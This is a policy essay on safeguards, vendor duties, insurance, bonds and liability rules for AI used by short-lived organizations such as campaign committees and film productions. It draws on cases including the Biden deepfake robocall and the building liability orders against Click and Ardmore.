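The organization should adopt rules written by someone else. A political party can write them for its candidates, a studio for its productions, a main contractor for a building site, and an established aid agency for the coalitions it joins. These organizations see many projects and can correct the rules after each one, which a single project cannot do.

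One named person should have the power to stop the AI system at once, as a safety officer in the Incident Command System can stop an unsafe act. This person should not also be responsible for the targets that the system helps to meet. On the film productions *Midnight Rider* and *Rust*, the person responsible for safety also had to keep the shoot moving. A team of twenty can rarely spare anyone full time, but it can give the role to its treasurer instead of the person counting phone calls. That person also needs the account password to be able to stop the system.

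An organization can give everyone a short list of permitted uses and have them ask the named person about anything else. A third of the professionals in the Campaigns & Elections survey had no policy of this kind, and a list of six uses would fill much of that gap. In the EU, the list would also help a deployer avoid unknowingly becoming a provider.

Someone other than the user should approve an AI output before the organization uses it in a way that is public or hard to reverse. Netflix makes a similar distinction between temporary material and final footage. The approver has to know that the output came from AI, which the acting chairman of the humanities endowment did not know.

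The organization should write its shutdown plan on the day it opens its AI account, because the people who know the passwords may leave before the organization closes, as many of DOGE's staff did. The plan should say who will export the records, who will receive them, which data to delete and who will answer complaints. It should also forbid staff from using personal accounts for the project's AI work, because nobody else can search or close those accounts.

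This set leaves out much of what a large company would do, such as running its own tests of the underlying model for bias or security flaws. Twenty people renting a product for three months could not do that work well, but they can check the instructions they gave the product and what it did in their project.

### The AI caller with these safeguards in place

In the earlier example, a council candidate's AI caller gave voters the wrong closing time. With internal safeguards, the committee would adopt its party's two-page rules in August, before the manager sets up the service, and name the treasurer as the person who can stop the calls. The treasurer would get a login and pause the caller once to check that the button works.

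Under the list of permitted uses, the caller may ask whom people support and describe the candidate's published positions, but may not state when or where to vote. A voter who asks will get the election office's telephone number. Removing this task, the most dangerous one, is more reliable than expecting busy people to get it right every time.

Somebody may still paste an old leaflet into the system's instructions in the last week of the campaign. The rules therefore require the treasurer to read every change before the next round of calls, then phone the system, posing as a voter, and ask when the polls close. If the system always gives the wrong time, one test call will reveal it, provided the treasurer knows the right answer. But if it gives the wrong time to one in ten people who ask, ten test calls have a 65% chance of revealing the error, and 29 have a 95% chance. The treasurer should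 therefore also listen to a sample of real calls each evening.

If the treasurer finds the mistake at noon on the day before the election, the best the committee can do is pause the caller, export the list of numbers it has reached and phone those people back with the right time. To do this, the committee needs the list within hours.

Under the shutdown plan, the treasurer downloads the recordings and instructions after the vote, before the subscription ends, passes them to the party, and deletes the voter list from the service. The voter who complains in January then reaches a person who can find out how many others heard the wrong time. Nobody can restore their votes, but the party can warn its other candidates about old leaflets.

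### Cost, delay and paper compliance

A committee with forty dollars left cannot hire a compliance officer, but these safeguards mostly take time rather than money. If the set-up takes four hours, each of ten script changes takes half an hour and the shutdown takes three hours, the total is twelve hours, plus the evening listening. Writing the rules takes less time per organization when many share them. If a party spends 40 hours on a set that 200 committees use, that is 12 minutes for each committee. The time is harder to justify for a committee that only wants a chatbot to correct its spelling, and such a committee needs little more than the list of permitted uses.

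Delay is a more serious objection, because people under a deadline avoid slow checks, as some contractors tried to do with work permits at the gas-storage site. If a campaign required approval for every email, staff would soon stop asking for it. Approval should therefore be required only rarely, and the approver should be easy to reach in the evening.

A disaster response team cannot always wait even ten minutes for someone to check an AI translation. A mistranslated evacuation order could send people toward the flood, but checking it could delay the order until it is too late to help. A permanent agency can prepare and check translations of common warnings in advance. When a team needs a new message at night and has no second speaker of the language, the person in charge may have to send the AI translation unchecked, and a sensible rule would allow that.

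Some strong evidence supports the objection that these safeguards may exist only on paper. *Rust* had a safety coordinator and a detailed industry bulletin on firearms, and neither prevented the shooting. A volunteer can tick a box saying that a second person read the script when nobody did. It helps to choose safeguards that involve an observable action. For example, someone can check whether the treasurer is able to pause the caller, and a test call leaves a dated recording. The party could ask for that recording before paying for the next month of calls.

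These measures mainly guard against haste and ignorance, and they will do little to prevent deliberate deception. If the candidate, manager and treasurer all want to mislead voters, they can approve the script themselves, and only someone outside the committee can stop the calls.

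## What vendors can be required to do

A committee that ignores its own safeguards still needs a vendor to supply its AI, and the vendor is an obvious place for an outside check. It will usually still be in business after the election, and it can close a customer's account within minutes. It can also spot problems that most of its customers never encounter. Suppose a fault in an AI caller affects one campaign in 200. A vendor serving 1,000 campaigns can expect five cases, and could fix the fault or warn the other campaigns.

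Vendors have the technical records too. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell et al., 2024) points out that a company running an AI system for users generally has access to everything the system produces. The company can in principle also see users' inputs, though it may choose not to keep them, to respect users' privacy.

A vendor can read a customer's script without knowing that the poll closing time in it is wrong. A vendor that faces penalties for its customers' conduct may also refuse doubtful requests, including requests for lawful speech, because a refusal costs it only one subscription. These refusals would hurt small campaigns most, since they have few people to do the work by hand.

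Vendors that face no penalties have an incentive to be less cautious. *Self-Regulation Won’t Prevent Problematic Political Uses of Generative AI* (Woolley and Trauthig, 2024) drew on interviews with candidates, consultants and political technology companies. Most said they followed unwritten rules, such as not misleading people about how to vote, but said these could bend when needed. One Democratic consultant had little faith in other vendors because "all they care about is making money". In WNYC's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*, a co-chief executive of Scale to Win, which serves progressive groups, said the risk of using generative AI outweighed the benefit. Other companies were selling AI text messages to candidates, so a cautious vendor may lose sales to them.

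### Two candidates' chatbots

In January 2024, a political committee supporting Dean Phillips, who was challenging President Biden for the Democratic nomination, hired the start-up Delphi to build a chatbot that imitated Phillips. The chatbot, Dean.Bot, used OpenAI's models and told visitors it was an AI tool. OpenAI, which did not allow campaign chatbots, suspended Delphi's account. According to NY1 (2024), Delphi said it had mistakenly believed that OpenAI's terms permitted the bot. An early OpenAI employee ran the committee, according to GZERO Media's *AI has entered the race to primary Joe Biden* (2024), so familiarity with the company did not prevent the mistake.

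The bot could still run after the suspension. AI News (2024) reports that Delphi first replaced ChatGPT with open-source tools and kept the bot running, then took it down. Delphi's business was making digital copies of people, and it probably wanted OpenAI's models for other customers. A committee with no business beyond the primary would have had less reason to take the bot down.

Jackson and Harper write that OpenAI also suspended Robert F. Kennedy Jr.'s chatbot, which returned after switching to another model supplier. WIRED's report from the time, *Robert F. Kennedy Jr.’s Microsoft-Powered Chatbot Is Back Online* (2024), does not mention a suspension by OpenAI. It says the campaign used LiveChatAI, a service that accessed OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft said that OpenAI's terms did not bind its customers and that the bot broke none of Microsoft's rules. After WIRED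 asked questions, the bot went offline on a Sunday and returned the next day, and none of the companies explained why.

WIRED's account is probably more reliable because it is more detailed and closer to the events. In both accounts the campaign got around OpenAI's ban, and if WIRED is right, it did so without changing models. The ban had a practical purpose. When reporters in New York and Alabama asked the bot how to register to vote, it sent them to a page about registering with Kennedy's party in California.

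When a reseller offers the same model on easier terms, a vendor therefore does not meet Kraakman's requirement that a gatekeeper be able to stop misconduct whatever the alternatives. But the effect of a suspension also depends on its timing. OpenAI suspended Delphi four days before the New Hampshire primary, when even a short search for a new supplier could have used up the time left. A day offline in March did Kennedy's campaign very little harm, because the election was eight months away. A short life makes it easier for an organization to escape punishment afterwards, but it also makes each day of delay more harmful, so vendors have some power in a campaign's last weeks. A mistaken suspension in those weeks is almost impossible to put right.

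OpenAI acted against other candidates' bots that year, including one in a mayoral race in Cheyenne, Wyoming, and another for a parliamentary candidate in Britain (Science Times, 2024). All of these bots were public and attracted reporters. An AI that phones voters one at a time is much harder for outsiders to notice, particularly in a small race. Federal campaign staff told Woolley and Trauthig that they were watching state and local campaigns to see what worked, because researchers and reporters were concentrating on national ones.

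### The robocall that imitated President Biden

On January 21, 2024, two days before the New Hampshire primary, thousands of voters received a recorded call in a copy of Biden's voice. It told them to save their vote for November, falsely implying that voting in the primary would prevent them from voting then. The *Forfeiture Order* (2024) from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telecommunications in the United States, names Steve Kramer, a political consultant, as the organizer. Gizmodo reports that Phillips's campaign had hired Kramer, but the order attributes the scheme to Kramer himself.

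Kramer emailed a script to an acquaintance at 8:57 on Saturday morning and had two versions of the recording by 10:13. The calls began on Sunday evening and displayed the phone number of a prominent local Democrat who knew nothing about them. The table lists who took part and the consequences each faced.

| Part in the calls | Who | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioned them and wrote the script | Steve Kramer | $6 million fine; acquittal on criminal charges; civil judgment for $22,500 and an injunction |
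| Made the recording | An acquaintance, for $150 | A subpoena from the FCC |
| Supplied the voice-cloning software | ElevenLabs | Banned the account responsible |
| Placed 9,581 calls | Voice Broadcasting, with equipment from Life Corporation, a company under the same ownership | Both accepted a consent judgment in the voters' lawsuit |
| Carried 3,978 of the calls | Lingo Telecom | $1 million penalty; settled the voters' lawsuit |

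A jury acquitted Kramer of all criminal charges in June 2025, though he had admitted creating the calls, according to New Hampshire Public Radio's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025). The League of Women Voters and three voters had also sued him, and he never appeared in that case. The U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025) explains that the acquittal did not block their claims, because a civil case requires less proof. It recommended $2,500 for each of the three voters, tripled because Kramer had acted knowingly. The final judgment in November permanently barred him from running such calls in any US election, the League of Women Voters reported. Kramer told the Associated Press he would not pay the voters, and he has also refused to pay the $6 million.

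Under the settlement in the Federal Communications Commission's *Order* (2024), Lingo agreed to pay, and the regulator promised not to use its findings to question Lingo's fitness to hold a license unless new evidence emerged. A carrier that wants to keep carrying calls has a strong reason to accept such a bargain. This is good evidence for placing duties on companies that need to stay in business. It does not show that vendors who rely on repeat business are careful, since Kramer claimed to have worked on campaigns in 38 states, and neither his reputation nor the prospect of future clients stopped him.

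AI vendors can learn from Lingo's mistake. American carriers rate each call by how far they can vouch for the number it displays. The top rating means the carrier knows its customer and has confirmed the customer's right to use that number. Lingo gave this rating to all 3,978 calls, but its customer was Life Corporation, and Kramer was a customer of Life's sister company. Lingo relied on Life's promise to check its own customers, on past research into Life and on 16 years of Life's traffic. It took no further steps to find out whether Kramer had the right to use the number.

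CyberScoop reported that Nathan Simington, an FCC commissioner, thought Lingo had "probably complied with industry standards" because the FCC had never set formal standards for these checks. A law that requires vendors to know their customers would need to define what they must check and how far down the chain of resellers the checks must extend.

### What the companies' own terms allow

AI companies set widely different terms for political customers. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, forbid political campaigning, and its *Political Campaigning Restrictions* explain what this covers. A campaign may use the company's models for research, budgets, internal memos or a speech that a person will deliver. It may not use them to produce campaign messages in bulk, decide which voters receive which message, or run a chatbot or caller that talks to the public. Human review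 does not make a prohibited message acceptable. The AI caller in the council race would break these rules even if everything it told voters were true.

Anthropic (2024) had an equally broad ban, which covered promoting any candidate, party or issue. Its later rules are narrower. Anthropic (2025) announced a revised policy that took effect that September. The policy prohibits political uses only if they deceive people, disrupt democratic processes or target voters, according to BrainAI Pro's *Anthropic tightens Claude usage policy, bans CBRN and high‑yield explosive assistance* (2025), which summarizes a report in The Verge. In April 2026, Anthropic listed deceptive campaigns, fake content meant to influence politics and misleading information about voting among the uses it forbids.

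ElevenLabs, the voice-cloning company that Kramer's acquaintance used, has also revised its rules. Its *An update on our preparation for elections* (2024) described a ban on campaigning and on imitating candidates. Its *Prohibited Use Policy* (2026), updated on October 9, applies to people who use its technology through a reseller, through another company's product or offline, so a customer in the position of Kennedy's campaign could not claim that the policy did not apply. WIRED found that the terms of Google, Meta, Microsoft and Mistral did not address politics directly in March 2024.

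AI companies' own accounts reveal little about how they enforce their rules. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), last updated two weeks before the midterms, states that the company restricts or ends access when it finds abuse, but names no campaign that lost access. Anthropic says it uses automated detection and has a team that investigates coordinated abuse. Sponsors spent heavily on AI-generated political ads in 2026, so many of them evidently found a company willing to supply the tools or got around a company's rules.

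A vendor can also withdraw a safeguard that it adopted voluntarily. OpenAI once made developers submit their applications and wait for approval. In October 2022 it stopped making them wait, and two weeks later it dropped registration and relied on monitoring. That may have been reasonable for a company gaining customers quickly, but a legal duty would have been harder to drop.

### Duties that would fit a short-lived customer

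Vendors could be required to verify each customer and record one person responsible for the account. US telephone rules already require carriers to do something similar. Lingo's settlement with the FCC added closer checks on information from customers and upstream providers, according to RCR Wireless News' *Settlement includes “historic” compliance plan, FCC says* (2024). The check would take a registered campaign committee a few minutes. It is harder for a flood-relief coalition with no legal entity. The coalition might have to name whichever volunteer signed up, and that volunteer may not want to answer for everyone else.

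Identity checks would not have stopped the Biden calls, because Kramer used a calling company that knew who he was. But the companies' records helped investigators find him. Lingo identified Life, which identified Voice Broadcasting, the company that had made the calls for Kramer. Investigators interviewed him 39 days after the calls.

A vendor's check on its customers can miss organizations that get access through a reseller. Since November 2026, OpenAI has required its approval for services that give other people direct access to its models, but not for applications that only use the models to power their own features. A customer-service chatbot company like LiveChatAI would probably fall under that exception, so it would have to verify its own customers for the check to work.

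The vendor could also ask when the customer expects to close. The telephone rules do not cover this, since they concern a caller's identity and right to a number, but the question would be easy to add to a sign-up form. In the council race, the vendor could have reminded the manager in early November to export the recordings and name someone to receive complaints. Customers should be able to change the date, since projects overrun. A dishonest customer could give a false date, but this does little harm if the vendor uses it only for reminders.

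Safe default settings would help customers who do not know the law. The FCC confirmed in February 2024 that its consent rules for artificial voices cover AI-generated ones. New Hampshire requires recorded political messages to identify who is sending and paying for them, and campaigns in North Dakota and California must tell people in the first message if they are talking to a virtual assistant. These duties fall mainly on the caller or the campaign. A vendor could have its product make the required announcements automatically, so hundreds of committees would benefit from its lawyers' work.

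Defaults can also supply local facts that the vendor does not know. OpenAI has connected ChatGPT to Democracy Works, which compiles voting information with state and local election officials. If the AI caller could take poll closing times only from such a source, the old leaflet would have done no harm. But an error in the shared source would reach every customer at once. Anyone who runs a downloaded model can remove its defaults, though a careless campaign is less likely to do so than a dishonest one.

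A default is too weak for some functions, so the vendor may need to block them or require approval. After the Biden calls, ElevenLabs created a list of "no-go" voices, which initially covered candidates for president or prime minister in the United States and Britain, GZERO Media reported. Such a list would be harder to maintain if it covered thousands of local candidates as well as a few national ones. It can also block legitimate speech. According to the same article, AI helped Imran Khan, Pakistan's former prime minister, deliver a campaign address from prison. An exception for candidates who prove their consent would allow this, but people who cannot prove consent could still use other voice-cloning software.

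Such limits also matter outside elections. OpenAI forbids customers from automating high-stakes decisions about employment, essential government services or safety components without human review, and the EU's AI Act will require human oversight in some of the same areas. A vendor can make its customers promise to have a person review these decisions, but it cannot easily tell whether the reviewer understands what they are approving.

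A duty to report incidents would draw on what vendors see across many customers. The AI Act includes such a duty for vendors of high-risk systems. OpenAI has published reports on misuse since February 2024, and ElevenLabs reserves the right to inform the authorities of serious risks, but Woolley and Trauthig found that such disclosure was far from normal in the industry. Reporting takes staff time and may expose the vendor to lawsuits. It can also conflict with confidentiality, which LiveChatAI cited when it would not confirm whether it served Kennedy's campaign. A vendor could avoid some of that conflict by describing the fault without naming the customer. It would have to report within days for the information to be useful to a campaign before it ends. If the product comes from a reseller, the company that developed the model may never hear of the incident.

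The hardest duty to enforce would be refusing people who return under a new name. Banning an account has little effect if its owner can easily open another, a problem Friedman and Resnick described. ElevenLabs banned the account used to make the Biden recording, but Kramer had an acquaintance make it, so he could presumably have paid somebody else to make the next one. The court's injunction applies to Kramer personally, whichever company he uses, but enforcing it depends on somebody noticing that he is involved.

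Vendors could share the names of people they have banned for serious abuse. That would make bans harder to evade, but it would also spread one company's mistake to all the others. OpenAI and ElevenLabs both offer appeals, but a campaign with three weeks left cannot wait a month for a decision. If the law required vendors to share bans, it should also require them to decide appeals within a few days.

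None of these duties would bind somebody who runs a downloaded model on their own computer. For large deployments without a vendor, Chan and colleagues suggest that companies that supply computing power could help with oversight. These companies would know even less than a vendor about what the customer was doing, and a small voice model may not need their equipment.

But somebody who makes a recording at home still needs a telephone network to send it to 9,581 people in about an hour. In the voters' lawsuit, the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire treated whoever takes the steps needed to physically place a call as the one who initiates it. A company whose AI caller dials voters itself may therefore be directly liable, while the maker of the underlying model is further removed from the call. Duties on the companies that place and carry AI calls may be harder to avoid than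 duties on model makers, provided each company checks who is behind its own customer.

### When the vendor closes first

Some vendors will shut down before their customers do. Character.AI, whose users talk with AI characters, went bankrupt in 2026, and a dispute followed over what would happen to the users' chats. A small company that sells AI callers could also go bankrupt, perhaps soon after an election, when many of its customers cancel at once.

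If a committee's AI vendor fails the day before the vote, the treasurer may be unable to download the list of people who heard the wrong closing time for the polls. Exporting the list every evening would protect the committee, and the law could require a failing vendor to keep downloads available for a short period.

If the vendor fails the following spring, the recordings may be among the few things it has left to sell. A customer that still exists can object to the sale or ask for its data back, but the committee will have closed by then. The voters whose voices and opinions were recorded have no account with the vendor and may not know the recordings exist. The contract should therefore set a date for deleting the recordings and forbid the vendor to sell them before then. Someone other than the committee, such as the party, should have the right to enforce those terms.

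## Who pays for harm after the organization has dissolved

If the party kept the recordings, the voter who complained in January can find out what went wrong, but the committee still has only forty dollars. Short-lived organizations usually act lawfully when they spend or distribute their money before claims arrive. The project ends, the organization pays its staff and suppliers, the owners take what remains (or the campaign spends it), and somebody closes the company. Claims arrive later because some harm takes years to appear and people need time to find out who caused it.

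Company law offers claimants some protection. Delaware, where many American companies register, requires a limited liability company that is closing to provide for claims likely to arise within ten years, based on the facts it knows. Owners who knowingly take money in breach of this rule may have to return it. In England, a claimant can ask a court to restore a dissolved company to the register, usually within six years. But a film company that never noticed its AI tool's mistakes would not know to provide for claims about them, and a restored company may have no money to pay a claim.

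Once the organization has dissolved, the claimant needs another source of money. The law can allow a claim against somebody else after the harm, or it can require the organization to arrange financial security before it starts work.

### Making associated companies pay

After the Grenfell Tower fire killed 72 people in 2017, Britain allowed claims against companies other than the builder. The Building Safety Act 2022 also extended the time limit for many claims about older homes from six years to thirty. But in *Crest Nicholson v. Ardmore*, the High Court judge Constable (2026) noted from parliamentary debates that members knew a longer limit would achieve little if the builder was a single-purpose company that had already closed.

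Section 130 of the Act therefore created the building liability order, which makes a company also liable for an associated company's liability relating to a particular building. The original liability must arise under the Defective Premises Act 1972, which concerns homes unfit to live in, or from a risk that spreading fire or structural failure poses to people's safety. Companies are generally associated if one controls the other or a third company controls both. The court can make the order only if it considers it "just and equitable".

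Closing the original company does not prevent an order. Selling it does not prevent one either, because the association need only have existed at some point between the start of the building work and the order.

The first order concerned a block of 14 flats in south London. In 2020 the residents' company agreed that Click St Andrews, a single-purpose company, would replace the pitched roof with three prefabricated penthouses. The residents would then buy the freehold, the ownership of the building and its land, for £100,000. *381 Southwark Park Road RTM Company Ltd v Click St Andrews*, by HKA, the consultancy whose engineer testified for the residents, reports that a crane lifted the penthouses into place in July 2021 while warnings of heavy rain and thunderstorms were in force. Rain got in, damaged several flats and forced people to leave. The residents' experts later found inadequate fire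 protection and weak beams.

Click St Andrews existed only to buy, develop and sell the building at issue in *381 Southwark Park Road RTM Company Ltd v Click St Andrews* (Jefford, 2024), and it depended on loans from its group. It was in liquidation by the time of the trial. In December 2024 the judge made Click Group Holdings, which owned Click St Andrews through another company and shared a director with it, liable as well.

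The leaseholders gained less from the order than this suggests. It covered only the fire and structural risks, but their losses came mostly, and perhaps entirely, from the rain. Click Group Holdings may also have had hardly any assets, and Jefford acknowledged that the order might be "of limited value".

Click Group Holdings had also guaranteed its subsidiary's obligations in the 2020 contract. According to *Reports from the courts* (Croft, Spannuth and Miklova, 2025), the residents' company sued both Click companies under that contract and won the damages it sought. The guarantee was broader than the order because it was not limited to fire and structural risks. But the individual leaseholders had no contract with the holding company, and a guarantee is worth little if the company that gave it has no money.

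### Ardmore and the £14.9 million order

In the next case, Ardmore Construction, a much larger builder, designed and built 19 apartment buildings in Portsmouth, finishing in 2009. After the Grenfell Tower fire, investigators reported combustible insulation and missing fire barriers in the buildings, and Ardmore's own expert rated the overall fire risk from the outer walls as high. In 2019 the Ardmore group reorganized, partly to keep old liabilities away from its newer companies.

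Ardmore Construction entered administration, a British insolvency procedure, on August 28, 2025. The next day an adjudicator ordered it to pay the developer, Crest Nicholson, £14.9 million. Adjudicators settle building disputes quickly, and their decisions bind the parties unless a court later decides otherwise. Constable accepted that the timing was a coincidence, but found that exposure to such claims had wholly or in significant part driven the company into administration. A document in the administration valued Crest's claim at £1.

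In April 2026 Constable made two orders against seven other companies in the group. One made them liable for the £14.9 million. The other, an "anticipatory" order, makes them liable for whatever a later trial finds Ardmore Construction owes Crest for unsafe or uninhabitable buildings in this development. He thought both sides would benefit from knowing, before they paid for a long trial, whether the other companies would have to pay any sum awarded.

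The group argued that Parliament had targeted single-purpose companies with few assets, which Ardmore Construction was not. Constable held that the Act's purpose was broader, to make those who caused building safety defects pay for them. He added that the reorganization and administration had the same effect as using a single-purpose company.

The group also said it had lost £1.94 million on the Portsmouth project, while Crest had made a profit. Constable gave this little weight, because otherwise unsuccessful builders could avoid the Act. He gave equally little weight to the group's claim that £15 million would be hard to find. But he thought a court could choose to transfer only part of a liability where fairness required it.

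Ten weeks later much of the group collapsed. Construction Enquirer's *Ardmore Construction Group collapses into administration* (2026) reports that the group's major London sites closed and that more than 100 staff were likely to be affected. Clients and lenders had become wary of the group's possible liabilities. The Court of Appeal had just agreed to hear the group's appeal quickly, and the parent group sought temporary protection from creditors while preparing its case.

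Building liability orders may therefore make it harder for later claimants to recover money. The orders determined who owed Crest money but set none aside for later claimants. Osborne Clarke's *English High Court refuses stay and appeal in landmark building liability order* (2026) warns that homeowners who discover defects later may have to claim as unsecured creditors, with little prospect of recovering much.

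Both companies did the work before the Act was passed, so neither case shows whether the threat of an order makes builders more careful. The threat may well do so in future, since a parent company that knows it could have to pay has a reason to supervise its subsidiary from the start.

### Could the same rule work for AI?

Section 130 would cover an AI mistake only if it made a building unsafe or a home unfit to live in. It could apply if a design tool left a fire barrier out of the drawings, but not if a camera system failed to warn a worker about an excavator. A new law could extend this liability to other serious harm from AI. A studio would then be liable for such harm caused by its one-film company, and construction partners would be liable for such harm caused by their joint venture.

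A rule based on control would miss many lasting organizations that shape a project. Netflix, for example, commissions films from production companies it does not own, so it would often escape liability even where its rules governed their use of AI. Lawmakers could define association more broadly, as they did for a related order that makes developers, landlords and their associates contribute to repairs. In a case Croft and colleagues describe, a tribunal ordered a developer and 75 associated bodies to pay £13.3 million towards repairs to a tower block in Stevenage.

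A broad definition can also include organizations that had nothing to do with the harm. Under the rules for these repair orders, two companies may count as associated because they once shared a director. Constable quotes an appeal judge who doubted that it would always be fair to make a charity pay because one of its volunteer directors also sat on a landlord's board.

Claimants must also find out which companies are associated. A court can order a company to disclose information to help them do this, but Rupert Choat, writing in the magazine *Building*, expects such orders to be rare and to bind only the original company. They would be of little use after that company had closed.

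### Money arranged before the work starts

Film investors usually want protection that does not depend on how much money the film company has left at the end. A completion guarantor promises lenders and distributors that the film will be finished and delivered as agreed. If the production runs out of money, the guarantor pays to finish it or repays the lenders. The guarantor typically charges a few percent of the budget, studies the script and schedule beforehand, receives daily reports, and can take over a production in trouble.

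A guarantor could easily ask about AI during these checks. But its main concern is delivery, which could make it reluctant to stop a shoot. It also owes nothing to anyone a documentary misrepresents with a false image. That person's best chance of compensation is usually errors and omissions insurance, which covers claims such as defamation and invasion of privacy. Distributors commonly require producers to buy it.

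SAG-AFTRA can require a producer who wants to hire its members to provide financial assurances, such as a deposit to cover actors' pay or a security interest in the film, which gives the union a claim on it ahead of ordinary creditors. A distributor may also have to sign an assumption agreement, which makes it responsible for paying residuals, the further payments that actors earn when a film is reused. This suits a company that will soon close because it moves the duty to the business that will receive the income. The union's new terms on selling digital replicas use the same idea.

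On building projects, a surety company can issue a performance bond, which protects the client if the contractor fails to do the work, and a payment bond, which protects subcontractors and suppliers. US law requires both on larger federal construction contracts. A surety that pays a claim can demand the money back from the contractor, and often from a small firm's owners personally. This liability gives contractors a reason to be careful, which ordinary insurance might weaken.

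Bonds can also tie up a contractor's property. Ardmore told the court that it expected to win a contract worth several hundred million pounds, which would require a bond of £25 million to £26 million. In its forecasts, it set aside £25.3 million of its property as security for that bond.

Project-wide insurance protects outsiders better. One policy can cover the client, the main contractor and the subcontractors, even for claims that arise years after completion. France requires builders to insure their liability for serious defects for ten years.

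| Financial security | Who can claim | Does it help an injured outsider? |
|---|---|---|
| Completion guarantee | Lenders and distributors | No |
| Union deposit, security interest or assumption agreement | Performers, usually through the union | No |
| Performance bond | The client | No |
| Payment bond | Subcontractors, suppliers and some workers | No |
| Liability insurance | The insured companies, when others make claims against them | Yes, if the policy covers the harm |

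British law lets a claimant pursue the insurer of a dissolved company directly, without restoring the company to the register. But the policy must still cover the claim. An "occurrence" policy covers harm that happens while it is in force, even if the claim comes later. A "claims-made" policy covers only claims made while it is in force, so a campaign that cancels one in November has no cover for a claim made in January unless it buys an extension. Policies for professional mistakes and technology failures are often claims-made.

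### What insurers cover in 2026

A short-lived organization's liability insurance may not cover harm caused by AI. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard wording for US insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability policies. One excludes bodily injury, property damage and harms such as defamation, while a narrower one excludes only defamation and similar harms. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion for policies that cover company directors and professional mistakes. Because insurers can choose whether to use these clauses, two film companies with apparently similar policies may have very different cover.

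Some insurers sell dedicated AI cover. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and Armilla began selling AI liability policies backed by Lloyd's of London underwriters in 2025. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company combines insurance for AI agents with a safety standard and testing. These products mainly suit vendors and established businesses, which have a system an insurer can examine and will use it long enough to justify the effort.

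Whether insurance pays can also depend on what caused the harm. Armilla's first policy was meant to pay when an AI system performed worse than it had in an initial assessment. The council candidate's AI caller would not have met that condition, because it was working normally when it repeated the old leaflet.

A vendor could solve several of these problems by buying one insurance policy for all its customers and including the cost in their subscriptions. The insurer would need to examine only one product, and the policy could continue after each campaign closed. It would need to cover customers' mistakes as well as faults in the product.

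### How large a bond must be

Suppose that checking an AI caller properly costs a committee $1,500 in staff time and cuts the chance of a $200,000 harm from 5% to 1%. The checks prevent $8,000 of expected harm. But the committee will have no money by the time anyone claims, so it is judgment-proof, and only half of such harms lead to a successful claim. If the committee stands to lose a bond of size B, the checks save it money only when

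0.04 × 0.5 × B > 1,500

The bond must therefore exceed $75,000 to change the behavior of a committee that cares only about money. It would have to be $200,000 to compensate everyone in full. At a premium of 3%, the smaller bond costs $2,250 and the larger one $6,000.

Buying a bond for a fixed premium would not give a campaign committee a financial reason to prevent harm. The surety cannot recover its money from a committee that no longer exists, so the committee loses only the premium even if a claim succeeds. The committee could instead deposit $75,000 of its own money, but few local campaigns could spare that much before an election. Alternatively, its political party could agree to repay the surety, which would give the party a reason to check on the committee.

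The surety could also charge careful committees less, much as insurers in Texas took oil producers' safety records into account. On the $200,000 bond, its expected payments are $1,000 for a committee that makes the checks and $5,000 for one that does not. If the surety could cheaply confirm that a committee had made the checks, it could offer a $4,000 discount, which would more than cover what the checks cost the committee.

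### A candidate committee and a flood-relief group

A candidate committee has no parent company, since the candidate is a person and the consultants are suppliers, so an order like those against Click and Ardmore could not be made against anyone. Lawmakers could make the party liable, but parties often have little control over local candidates, and a party that had to pay for their mistakes would probably demand more control. This would not cover independent candidates, who have no party.

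Financial security fits a committee better, as long as it is required only for risky uses, such as an AI system that talks to voters on its own. Even so, $2,250 may be a large part of a council candidate's budget. A party arranging cover for 200 committees could probably negotiate a lower price, which would put independents at a disadvantage. In the United States, a compulsory bond for political calls might also face a constitutional challenge as a burden on political speech. Cover through the vendor would at least be available to every candidate on the same terms.

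The strongest argument against a universal bond requirement is that volunteer disaster groups may be unable to get a bond. Suppose twelve people set up an AI translation service during a flood. They have no accounts for a surety to examine and perhaps no legal entity to sign the bond. If the law required one, they might give up or start work without telling anyone. If they gave up, flood victims would go without their help, and nobody could bring a claim for that loss.

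A permanent charity or emergency agency could instead extend its own insurance to groups that register with it and follow its rules. For groups that don't register, the state could use a public fund to compensate people who suffer serious harm. Volunteers would then have no financial reason to take care, but many students in the German liability experiment took care without one, and people who volunteer after a flood are probably at least as considerate.

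### Holding the people in charge liable

The people who ran a short-lived organization remain after it closes, and it is harder for them to change their names than to form a new company. Limited liability generally does not protect them from claims over their own wrongdoing.

Building liability orders apply only to companies. In the Stevenage case, the tribunal defended its similar order by pointing out that it did not expose individual members to unlimited personal liability. An owner's money can still matter indirectly. When the Ardmore companies asked to delay payment, the court considered what their ultimate owner could provide. According to Osborne Clarke, the lack of any evidence from him was alone enough to defeat the request.

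Other laws apply to individuals directly. Since 2021, the British government has been able to investigate the directors of dissolved companies, seek to disqualify them from running others, and ask a court to make them compensate creditors. In US federal elections, a committee's treasurer can be personally liable for knowingly breaking campaign finance law or recklessly neglecting the treasurer's duties.

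Personal liability does not guarantee payment, since individuals may have little money or refuse to pay, as Steve Kramer did after the Biden robocalls. It can also discourage volunteers from overseeing the AI. A treasurer who agrees to be the person who can stop an AI caller would be easy to sue, and few would accept that role if an honest mistake could cost them their savings.

The US Volunteer Protection Act of 1997 generally protects volunteers for nonprofit organizations and public bodies from liability for ordinary carelessness, but not for gross negligence or deliberate wrongdoing. A similar rule for AI could hold people personally liable if they knowingly deceived the public, ignored a fault they knew about, or paid out an organization's last money when they knew a claim was coming. Somebody who pasted in an old leaflet by mistake would not be liable, so the voters who heard the wrong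 closing time would still depend on insurance or a bond.

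## Audits that fit an organization lasting months

No matter who pays for the harm, a claimant first has to show what the AI system did, and an insurer or surety will want the same evidence. An auditor can ask a long-lived company for that evidence a year later, but a short-lived organization may have none left by then.

### When the logs run out

Suppose a campaign uses an AI system from month 1 to month 9, and each log is deleted automatically after six months. An investigator who requests the logs on the closing day can get everything since month 3. By month 14, only the logs made since month 8 remain, if anyone still holds them, and by month 16 there are none. A yearly audit due in month 12 could cover only four of the nine months, with no staff to interview, and it may never happen because a closed campaign has no reason to order one.

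The problem arises because the vendor counts the six months from the day the system makes each log. If the vendor counted from the closing date instead, all nine months of logs would survive until month 15. The oldest would then be about fourteen months old, which is a long time to keep recordings of voters, but keeping them would not be expensive.

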